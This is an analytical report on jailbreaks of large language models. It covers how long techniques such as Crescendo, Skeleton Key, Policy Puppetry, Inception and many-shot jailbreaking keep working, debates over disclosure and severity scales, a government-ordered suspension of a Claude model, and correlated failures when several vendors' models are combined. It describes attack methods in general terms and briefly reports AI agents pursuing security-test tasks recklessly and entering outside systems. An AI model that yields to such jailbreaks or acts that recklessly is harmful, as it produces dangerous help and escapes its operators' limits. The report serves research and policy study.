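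Mindgard says the same prompt also worked on several other models, though it describes results only for Grok. It reported the Grok problem to its developer, xAI, on 12 June and received an automated response the same day. Its timeline records no further reply before Mindgard published on 14 July. In October, Kern (2026) reported in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* that researchers had bypassed OpenAI's and Google's filters against nude images and that newer models might be even more vulnerable.

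### Is a jailbreak a security flaw?

A typical security flaw lets attackers do something the system should not permit them to do, such as read another customer's files. Microsoft argues that a jailbreak like Skeleton Key is different because the attacker already has legitimate access to the model. The attack gets the model to do more of what it can already do but would normally refuse. By itself, it does not expose other users' data or give the attacker control of the system. DeepSeek made a similar distinction in its reply to CERT/CC.

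Vendors probably also have a practical reason not to accept every jailbreak as a security flaw. A software developer can often correct the faulty code and announce which version is safe. But a model's refusals depend on learned probabilities, so after a fix the vendor may only be able to say that a jailbreak succeeds less often. If vendors accepted every jailbreak, they would have many reports they could never confidently close.

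Microsoft's reasoning also implies that the risk will grow. If a jailbreak unlocks whatever a model can do, it becomes more serious when the model is more capable or can access a customer's files and accounts. The US government has already treated such a failure as a security matter in its restrictions on Claude Fable 5.

Treating jailbreaks as model behaviour affects who gets paid for finding them. Anthropic's 2025 bounty depended on how many of the ten weapons questions a jailbreak got the model to answer. A method that produced scam messages on eight companies' models, but no weapons information, would have earned nothing. The providers that turned away Fire and colleagues excluded all jailbreaks from their bounties. Someone whose report falls outside every programme has less reason to wait for a fix before publishing.

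Fixes for jailbreaks are harder to track than fixes for ordinary software flaws. Software flaws often receive a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue and helps customers find out which versions are affected and whether a fix exists. CERT/CC's note on the two jailbreaks lists no CVE number and no affected or fixed versions. A company can also change a hosted model or its filters without telling customers. A ChatGPT or Gemini user could learn from the note that both jailbreaks had worked there, but would have had to try them to find out whether they still did.

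## How long did the jailbreaks keep working?

At least one cross-vendor technique still worked two years after it was published, and a researcher says one set of exact prompts still worked on Claude after Anthropic had marked the report as resolved. Most other jailbreaks' lifetimes are known only roughly, because few people rerun old attacks.

### Why lifetimes are hard to measure

Nobody directly observes the moment a jailbreak stops working. A tester who succeeds with a jailbreak in March and fails with it in September knows only that it stopped working at some point in between. If the tester never tries again after March, the March success shows only that the jailbreak lasted at least until then.

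A jailbreak that still works may also fail a retest by chance, because models' outputs are partly random. A prompt that works 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.95²⁰), so two or three failures are little evidence that an old jailbreak has stopped working. It would take 59 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 5%.

A company can also update a hosted model or its filters without announcing it, so two tests of "Claude" or "ChatGPT" a month apart may be tests of different systems. Older versions often remain available through an API or another company's cloud, so a jailbreak that no longer works in the chatbot may still work on the version a business built its software on. An open-weight model doesn't change unless someone retrains it. If Skeleton Key worked on a copy of Llama 3 70B in 2024, it should still work on that copy today if nobody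 has added outside defences.

The most informative retest would run the old attack on both the old and new versions of a model. If the attack failed only on the new version, a change in the model would be the likely reason. If it failed on both, the tester might have copied the attack wrongly, or the hosting company might have added a filter. Once a vendor withdraws the old version, outsiders can no longer make this comparison.

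A jailbreak that fails on today's models may work on later ones. Encoded requests failed when Goldstein and colleagues tried them in 2023 but worked on most of the newer models in late 2024. The Context Compliance Attack likewise failed on Llama 2 but worked on Llama 3.1.

The answer also depends on whether "the jailbreak" means the exact prompt, the technique or the underlying weakness. The technique can still work after a vendor blocks the exact prompt, and the weakness can remain after the vendor blocks the technique.

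### Old prompts and old tricks

Shen and colleagues, in *Do Anything Now* (2023–24), tracked jailbreak prompts shared online and found some that had been there for more than 240 days. How long a prompt circulates can differ from how long it works, because people may keep sharing it after a vendor has blocked it or stop sharing it while it still works. But vendors have plenty of time to find a prompt that stays public for eight months.

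Fire and colleagues built their jailbreak from a technique that had been public for more than seven months, and Futurism reported that it still worked on many of the leading models. This is evidence of how long the technique lasted, but it doesn't show that the original text still worked.

Another old trick is "Grandma", in which the user asks the model to play a grandmother who gives out dangerous information. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Kela used it successfully in tests that apparently targeted Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL. According to the same article, OpenAI has patched ChatGPT against many jailbreaks over the years, but researchers keep finding new ones.

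A technique can stop working at different times for different vendors. The popular role-play prompt that Wei and colleagues tried in 2023 often worked on GPT-4 but never on Claude, so any end date for that jailbreak would have to specify the vendor.

### Known jailbreaks on successive Claude models

0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI systems, keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks and runs all of them against each new model on its release. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, gives the number that worked on three successive Anthropic models:

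| Model | Catalogued jailbreaks that worked | Change from the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 130 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91 | −30% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11 | −88% |

The count for Fable 5 is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access on 12 June 2026, before 0DIN had finished testing. Hall expected the number to rise once the model returned. The article doesn't say how much of the catalogue 0DIN had tried before the suspension, so the true drop from 91 could be much smaller than 88%.

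Hall also doesn't give the size of the catalogue. If it held 200 jailbreaks, Opus 4.7 was vulnerable to most of them, but if it held 5,000, the model resisted more than 97%. The catalogue may also have grown between tests, in which case later models faced more attacks and the fall from 130 to 91 understates the improvement.

Testing a new model only on jailbreaks that worked on an older one can make the new model look safer than it is. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks, and two equally weak models are each vulnerable to their own random 100. About ten of the attacks that worked on the old model will also work on the new one, so the count falls by 90% although the new model is no safer. This would distort 0DIN's comparison if many of the 130 jailbreaks came from people attacking Opus 4.7 itself. The comparison is fairer if 0DIN took all three counts on release day, which is its stated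 practice.

Some of the drop may also come from the classifiers and other defences around Fable 5 instead of from its own safety training.

0DIN sells a scanner for this kind of testing and advertises it in the article. The company therefore has a reason to stress that old jailbreaks still work, but not to exaggerate how quickly they are failing. This makes the downward trend more believable than the article's warnings about the jailbreaks that still work. The results cover only one vendor, so they can't show how long the same jailbreaks lasted on models from OpenAI or Google.

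Eleven jailbreaks nevertheless worked on a new flagship model within hours of its release, without any new research. This is consistent with Timm and colleagues finding no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, because 0DIN could count a jailbreak that didn't work on a wide range of requests. 0DIN was also rerunning jailbreaks it already had, and one that failed might work again with new wording.

Another way to follow progress is to measure how long a model takes to break. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies compares two unnamed models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about ten minutes with a public attack it already knew, but needed more than seven hours for the second. Davies calls the measure rough, and it depends on the attackers' skill. But a count of working jailbreaks would miss that an old technique can become too slow for casual users long before it stops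 working for experts.

New techniques can also appear soon after a defence withstands earlier ones. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking in February 2026, a month after Anthropic reported that its latest classifiers had withstood universal jailbreaks. CNAS describes it as one of a more powerful group of methods and notes that closed models had been hard to attack because attackers could not see their internal parameters.

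### The named techniques

Many-shot jailbreaking was published in April 2024, and within months Meta had trained Llama 3 against it. But in 2025, Kim and colleagues still jailbroke Llama 3.1, from the same model family, with a closely related attack. How long the technique kept working therefore depends on how much an attacker can change it before it counts as a different one.

The best evidence that many-shot jailbreaking had become less useful against defended systems is that it was not among the strategies that succeeded against Anthropic's 2025 prototype classifiers. However, that prototype was too strict for a real product.

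When Microsoft tested Skeleton Key in April and May 2024, GPT-4 resisted the attack from users, but seven other models did not. These results don't show when, or whether, Skeleton Key stopped working on the hosted models. A vendor or customer could check whether it still works by rerunning it on current models with Microsoft's public testing toolkit.

The evidence for Policy Puppetry is better. Some Hacker News users could not get it to work in their first informal attempts, so again there is no clear date for its first failure. Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues found that the published template still worked on some requests to gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI released more than three months after the template became public. They tested none of the models on HiddenLayer's original list, so their results don't show whether those vendors had fixed the problem.

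Of Microsoft's three techniques, Crescendo has been shown to work for the longest time. Russinovich and colleagues published it in April 2024, and 25 months later Conley and Chang reported that it still succeeded about a fifth of the time, on average, against closed models from five developers. The original success rates were much higher, but the two studies used different requests and scoring, so the lower rate isn't proof that Crescendo became less effective.

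Crescendo probably lasted because it has no fixed text to block. Each message builds on the model's last answer, so every conversation is different. Policy Puppetry, by contrast, uses a template, and vendors could look for its specific wording from the day HiddenLayer published it.

### What happened with Inception

The exact prompts reported to have kept working longest were for Inception, a jailbreak that uses nested fictional scenarios. The CERT Coordination Center described it on 25 April 2025 and listed Claude among the affected services.

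On 14 July 2026, IEEE Spectrum published Kuszmar's *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), which describes several weaknesses shared by nearly all major models. According to a summary by AInauten News (2026), the article opens with a game of Fortnite in the autumn of 2025, in which the game's Darth Vader character explained to Kuszmar and a colleague, Matthew Gore-Kormanik, how to count cards at blackjack and how to make napalm. Kuszmar concludes that companies should slow deployment and be more open, and calls for large-scale safety research before society relies further on these systems.

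The Fortnite story suggests that products built on language models also had such weaknesses months after the CERT Coordination Center's notice. It doesn't show that Inception still worked, because the summary doesn't link the incident to a particular jailbreak.

*Anthropic*, a Greek news item published by iGuRu.gr on 5 December 2026 under the byline "newsbot", relays a security researcher's account of seven ways to jailbreak language models. The jailbreaks had produced instructions for Molotov cocktails and methamphetamine, and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant. According to the researcher, two of the seven worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked both "resolved" after the researcher reported them.

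A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, the researcher tried Inception again and found that the same prompts still worked on Claude. The researcher thinks even the most basic blocklist should have stopped them, and says Anthropic did not answer emails about the problem.

The researcher is almost certainly Kuszmar. iGuRu.gr links to the IEEE Spectrum article, dates the researcher's earlier account to July and names the jailbreak Kuszmar reported.

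The Greek report appeared just over 19 months after the CERT Coordination Center's notice, but the test took place earlier. The order of events in the report suggests that the test followed the July article. If so, the prompts still worked more than 14 months after the notice, and perhaps as long as 19 months after it. The total time they worked would be longer, because Anthropic was notified seven weeks before the notice came out.

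If the account is accurate, this failure is worse than most in the public record. Vendors usually block known wording first, and attackers get around the block by changing it, but here the attacker reportedly used the same wording. Anthropic may have felt less pressure to block the prompts because the notice did not include them, but the researcher says the company had received the report directly.

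"Resolved" could mean that Anthropic closed the report without changing anything. Anthropic may instead have fixed the version of Claude that was current at the time, and a later version may have become vulnerable again. Or a fix may have made the prompts less likely to work without stopping them completely, in which case a persistent tester would eventually succeed. The CERT Coordination Center's record contains no statement from Anthropic, so it doesn't show which of these happened.

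The evidence is one researcher's claim, reported by a news site without a response from Anthropic. Kuszmar is also campaigning for companies to slow down, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation but not to dismiss the claim. A convincing replication would include the Claude version, how the tester accessed it, the number of attempts and the full answers.

iGuRu.gr adds that the researcher connects the unanswered reports with incidents in which Claude agents entered outside systems. That connection is weak. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that its models had pursued assigned tasks recklessly during security tests. No user had to jailbreak them first.

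### Prompts, techniques and weaknesses compared

Many of the prompts have stopped working, but the weaknesses they exploited remain. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic, responding to the claimed Fable 5 jailbreak, called coaxing a model past its refusals a longstanding limitation of nearly all language models. In a statement that Hall quotes, Anthropic also said it suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. The company has an interest in presenting the problem as universal, but tests of its competitors' models support that view.

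Two years after Skeleton Key, human testers could still sometimes get OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to break the ranking of instructions, even after special training. Policy Puppetry appears to exploit models' tendency to judge a text's authority partly by its style, and Edelman and colleagues still found that tendency in the recent models they tested in 2026. Neither study retested the original jailbreak, and the second concerned prompt injection, but both found a closely related weakness in newer models.

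The dates in this table are minimums, since a jailbreak may have worked for longer than the evidence shows.

| Level | Case | Made public | Still working | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | Inception, on Claude | April 2025, without the prompts | Probably the second half of 2026 | Weak: one researcher's account, reported second-hand |
| Exact prompt | Policy Puppetry template | April 2025 | August 2025 or later, on gpt-oss-20b | Good for that model, which was not on the original list |
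| Exact prompt | 11 jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalogue | Various dates | June 2026, on Claude Fable 5 | Moderate: a count from one company, without success rates |
| Technique | Many-shot jailbreaking | April 2024 | 2025, on Llama and Qwen models | Moderate: most prompts also encouraged misbehaviour |
| Technique | Crescendo | April 2024 | May 2026, on closed models from several developers | Strong that it still worked, weak on whether it had declined |
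| Technique | Skeleton Key | June 2024 | May 2024, in Microsoft's original tests | Weak: these tests came before publication |
| Underlying weakness | Imperfect ranking of instructions | By April 2024 | 2026, on GPT-5-Mini | Strong for that model |
| Underlying weakness | Judging authority by style and format | By April 2025 | 2026, on models from several developers | Strong for prompt injection, indirect for jailbreaks |

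## Should a jailbreak that works on many models be published?

There is a much stronger case for telling the public that a cross-vendor jailbreak exists, and what weakness it uses, than for publishing a prompt that works on current models. Past disclosures have varied in how much detail they gave. In 2023, Wei and colleagues sent preliminary results to OpenAI and Anthropic, which acknowledged them, and then published descriptions of their attacks without the exact prompts for the strongest ones. In April 2025, HiddenLayer published complete templates, and a day later CERT/CC described two other jailbreaks in a few sentences each.

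### Reasons to publish

Publication can put pressure on a vendor that ignores private reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe one such report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper, who has found several universal jailbreaks, emailed xAI about one, included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that, besides being overworked, vendors may stay silent because acknowledging a danger in writing creates a record that could later help someone sue them for negligence.

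Press attention sometimes gets a vendor to act when email doesn't. This happened with the violent images that Mindgard reported to OpenAI, though the fix was narrow. Much of the pressure comes from the news that a jailbreak works, and a finder can publish that news without the prompt.

Publication also helps deployers, the companies that build products on other companies' models. A deployer that knows about a jailbreak can add a filter, limit what its chatbot can access, or switch models. For most of these decisions, it needs to know only which models are vulnerable and to what kind of attack. But it needs a working example to test a filter properly, and attackers can also use a public example. Microsoft accepted that trade-off when it added Skeleton Key to its public testing toolkit.

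Outsiders also need details to check a finder's claims. Chen and colleagues could measure Policy Puppetry's success rates on new models only because HiddenLayer had released its template, and their results undercut the company's broadest claim. A trusted tester could run the same tests in private, but the public would depend on what the tester and the vendors chose to reveal.

### Reasons to hold back

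A prompt that works on eight companies' services gives an attacker eight targets, and some will probably still be vulnerable when the finder publishes. If each vendor has an independent 80% chance of blocking the prompt within 60 days, the chance that all eight will have blocked it by then is only 17% (0.8⁸). Even the vendors that succeed may have blocked the prompt or the technique without removing the weakness.

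The best reply to the case against publishing is that secrecy doesn't last. Goldstein and colleagues found their encoded-request attack shortly after another team had released a similar one. Researchers who wait for a complete fix before publishing may also wait forever. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of reliably jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300 each, so one more published method may add little to what a skilled attacker can already get from those two models.

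That reply is less persuasive for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood the same tests. It also doesn't account for people who can't build a jailbreak but could copy one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with troubleshooting weapons and planning attacks. If jailbreaking takes training, a ready-made prompt saves an attacker some of that effort.

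### Why ordinary software is different

With ordinary software, a patch usually ends the embargo, the period in which whoever found the flaw agrees to stay silent. Publication still carries some risk, because attackers can sometimes work out how to exploit the flaw from the report or the patch. But customers who install the patch are protected against that flaw, and publication gives them a reason to install it quickly.

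Jailbreaks don't fit this pattern well. Fixes are often partial, so there is no obvious date for ending the embargo. Customers of a hosted model have nothing to install, so a public notice helps them less than a software advisory would. People who run an open-weight model themselves can at least add a filter.

Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, citing methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two positions are compatible if Google is referring to fixing the underlying weakness and its critics are referring to blocking a particular technique. An embargo on publication could then end when the main vendors can block the technique, or after a fixed period if some of them never act.

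### Anthropic's argument from 2024

When Anthropic published many-shot jailbreaking in April 2024, it argued that models did not yet pose catastrophic risks but future ones might. It therefore considered this the right time to work on such flaws, before anyone could use them on a more dangerous model.

The first part of this argument no longer holds, at least for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic has an interest in advertising its model's abilities, but the original argument also rested on its own assessment of the risk. Fable 5, the version for general use, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but different safeguards. A jailbreak that defeated all those safeguards could therefore give an ordinary customer abilities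 that Anthropic reserves for a few trusted partners.

The argument also had a weakness in 2024, because its estimate of the danger of publishing was based on the models then on sale, and a technique can outlast them. Crescendo, published in the same month, still worked on closed models 25 months later. Publishing an attack on a weak model may therefore also harm users of a much stronger one.

Meta did train Llama 3 against many-shot jailbreaking within months, as Anthropic had wanted developers to do. But Meta may have acted on either the paper or one of Anthropic's private briefings, so its response doesn't show that publication was necessary. The argument for publication is still a good reason to find and report flaws early, but it no longer justifies publishing working prompts for the most capable models.

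### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that the government's letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5, for which it had received only verbal evidence. It said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It also said that, in a demonstration, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

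The government's reasoning is known mostly second-hand. *Suspending Fable 5 access*, an anonymous repost, cites an administration official who told Axios that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Anthropic later said the claim came from a report by Amazon researchers, but described the jailbroken model as Fable 5, not Mythos.

Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

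These comparisons are the right way to judge how serious the jailbreak was, because they measure what it added to the tools attackers already had. If they are accurate, it added very little. But they come from Anthropic, whose product was off the market, and the company's description of the behaviour as routine defensive work doesn't fully fit the exploit code. In a later post on its safeguards, Anthropic lists exploit development among the activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. The jailbreak therefore seems to have produced at least one answer of a kind the company meant to prevent.

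Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the order, arguing that a narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. This objection is strong, since no developer has shown that its model resists every narrow jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

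Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model was available worldwide again the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The new classifier rejects harmless programming tasks more often, as The Decoder also reported.

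Siddiqui (2026), in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*, warned that if the government treated every company as it treated Anthropic, any newly discovered flaw could shut down an American AI product. The same reasoning could justify suspending every model affected by a cross-vendor jailbreak at once.

### A shared scale of severity

The dispute would have been easier to settle if the government and the companies had agreed on how to measure a jailbreak's severity. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Graders add up scores on four criteria:

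| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | A trusted finder keeps it secret, or finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

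A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been severe, but the same output today would rate CJS-0 because every scanner can detect the flaw.

A finder who publishes a secret jailbreak raises its discoverability, the last criterion, from zero to the maximum, which can make the jailbreak more severe. The vendor then has to respond more urgently, which a frustrated finder may want.

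The scale's "breadth" score counts the tasks a technique unlocks, not the developers whose models it affects, so a jailbreak of one model could receive the same score as a jailbreak of eight. Graders may raise a score when the calculation understates the danger, for example because no fix is likely soon, and they could do so for cross-vendor jailbreaks. Anthropic also has an interest in how the scale works. Going by its account of the Amazon report, the jailbreak described there would rate at or near the bottom.

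The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws. Its criteria of capability gain, scope and ease of use resemble Anthropic's. The shared scale was still only a proposal, but it came within five months of the June case.

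### The jailbreak that Pliny withheld

In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator, the hacker who had claimed a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June, announced a method that supposedly worked on all models but did not release it, citing a fear of "more model bans". Neither the method nor any independent confirmation that it works has become public.

The claim is hard to assess without knowing which models Pliny tried, what they answered and how often the method worked. The disputed June claim is not much help. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents and published the model's alleged system message, which Anthropic has not confirmed as genuine.

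FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that month, but this doesn't refute the new claim either. Its testers combined simple public techniques, whereas Pliny may have used something new or counted a single forbidden answer as success. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that other testers did find a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

Pliny's stated reason for withholding the method was the government's likely reaction, not the danger of misuse. If the method works, withholding it keeps the models available but does not make them safer. Even a private report could lead to a ban, because Anthropic promised after the June suspension to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. A finder who fears another shutdown may now hesitate to tell even the vendor, which would help only attackers.

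### Proposed rules for disclosure

Existing bug bounties are poorly suited to jailbreaks that work across vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies require the finder to join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. It is unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one of these programmes may then warn a second vendor, so the finders of the most widely applicable jailbreaks face the greatest legal uncertainty.

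Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected vendors, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. But it doesn't pay, and it covers only one kind of harm on one model.

The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classifies universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities. Transluce normally tells the developer about a flaw first and publishes within 60 days, unless both agree to a longer wait and the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the problem. If a flaw may affect other models, Transluce may also tell their developers and the companies that host them. It can withhold dangerous details, especially when the flaw is in an open-weight model that nobody can patch. It can also keep some attack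 texts private to test later whether a fix worked.

Two parts of this policy are unclear. Transluce defines a security vulnerability as one with a specific and feasible technical fix, but a cross-vendor jailbreak may have no such fix. Transluce could then treat it as a "behavioral flaw", for which it decides case by case whether to warn developers. The 60-day period begins when Transluce notifies the affected developers, but the policy doesn't specify which date counts if it notifies them at different times.

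Transluce designed its policy to comply with AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum. The standard requires evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover. That makes an evaluator's conduct more predictable, but two evaluators with different policies could still treat the same jailbreak differently.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard flaw reports, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to every organisation it may affect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks against a common standard, notify all the affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and help the finder publish after a limited embargo. Participating developers would pay for the bounties.

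| Rule or proposal | May other affected vendors be told? | When can the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons jailbreaks | Unclear | Only with the developer's consent |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity programme for Fable 5 | Yes | After coordinating the timing with Anthropic |
| Transluce's policy | Yes, at Transluce's discretion | Normally within 60 days of notification |
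| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse | Yes, all at the same time | After a limited embargo |

The clearinghouse fits cross-vendor jailbreaks best because it removes the need for separate reports and gives every vendor the same deadline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would still keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but would let finders describe their work in general terms after the embargo. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments and could benefit from a larger role for outside testers, but that doesn't make the conflicting deadlines and agreements less of a problem.

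FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that researchers from six US universities released in July 2026, may be a first version of this system. It sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process, so one report can reach many vendors. But it can't make them answer, and six of the seven companies that CERT/CC contacted in 2025 gave no public statement.

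## Does using models from several developers limit the damage?

Using models from several developers limits the damage in some systems and increases it in others, depending on how the system combines them. Suppose a company uses three models and a jailbreak works on one of them. The attack succeeds if the attacker can choose which model to use, but fails if the system acts only when all three agree.

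Most arrangements are versions of four designs:

- Separate agents: a company runs many AI agents, each on one of several models.
- Fallback: the system passes a request to another model if the first one fails or refuses, or lets users pick any model.
- Joint decision: several models consider the same request, and the system acts only if a majority, or all of them, approve.
- Cross-checking: one developer's model does the work and another developer's model reviews it.

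### A worked example

Suppose a company uses three models, and 20% of attacks succeed against each one. If the failures are independent, an attack has a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of defeating all three models and a 48.8% chance (1 − 0.8³) of defeating at least one.

Now suppose that one attack in ten works on all three models for a shared reason. Each model's total failure rate stays at 20% if it fails independently on 11.1% of the other attacks (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2). The chance that all three fail is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³, or 10.1%, and the chance that at least one fails is 36.8%.

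| | One model for everything | Three models, independent failures | Three models, some shared failures | Design for which it matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of agents compromised | 20% | 20% | 20% | Separate agents |
| At least one model fails | 20% | 48.8% | 36.8% | Fallback |
| At least two models fail | 20% | 10.4% | 13.1% | Majority vote |
| Two particular models both fail | 20% | 4% | 11.1% | Cross-checking |
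| All three models fail | 20% | 0.8% | 10.1% | Unanimous approval, or losing every separate agent |

When separate agents are split equally among the models, the average loss is the same in every column. Mixing models only changes how the losses are spread. A successful attack compromises every agent if they all use one model, but often only a third of them if they are split among three. That matters to a company that could keep running with a third of its agents compromised but not with all of them.

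A fallback across three models is riskier than using one model. Shared weaknesses reduce that extra risk because the models' failures overlap more. When all three models must approve a request, shared weaknesses instead make a successful attack about 13 times as likely, but this setup is still half as risky as using one model.

These figures are for a single attack. If an attacker tries ten unrelated ones, the chance that at least one gets past unanimous approval is 7.7% if the models' failures are independent and 66% if they are shared.

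### How independent are the failures?

For two defences that face the same input, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the exact relationship:

chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. In the worked example, ρ is 0.44 when some failures are shared, which raises the chance that both models fail from 4% to 11.1%.

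Engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the system follows the majority of the outputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the method to 1978. The method depends on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports Knight and Leveson's experiment testing that assumption, whose results they first presented in 1985.

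*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports on an experiment with 27 versions of one program, which people at two universities wrote independently from the same specification. Each version was extremely reliable on its own, but several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

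Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and the researchers used *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* to accuse them of inaccuracies. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, argued that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail. Teaching notes from the University of Washington suggest that extra versions may bring an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one. Similarly, in the worked example, a third model that shares weaknesses with the other two adds far less protection than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

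Language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

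On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, and more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models became more similar as they became more capable. A company that buys the best model from each of three vendors may therefore get less variety than it expects.

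These results don't measure the correlation between jailbreaks. The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, so comparing the agreement with random choice makes it look more surprising than it is.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. They counted how many different attacks it took to compromise every model in a group. If one attack works on models A and B and another works on C, the count is two. The count ranges from one, when a single attack works on every model, to the number of models in the group, when no attack works on more than one.

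The average was 5.4 attacks per harmful request for eight models from five providers, and 3.3 for a less varied group of five Qwen models and one Llama model. Relative to group size, the more varied group was harder to compromise (0.68 attacks per model compared with 0.54), as expected if diversity helps.

The researchers then trained the models in each group on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and afterwards on answers from Claude Opus 4.6:

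| Group | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 training | After further Claude Opus 4.6 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five providers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

Testing each model separately could miss much of this change. In another group of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1's answers reduced average individual robustness by 5.3% but reduced the number of attacks needed to compromise 85% of the group by 15.0%.

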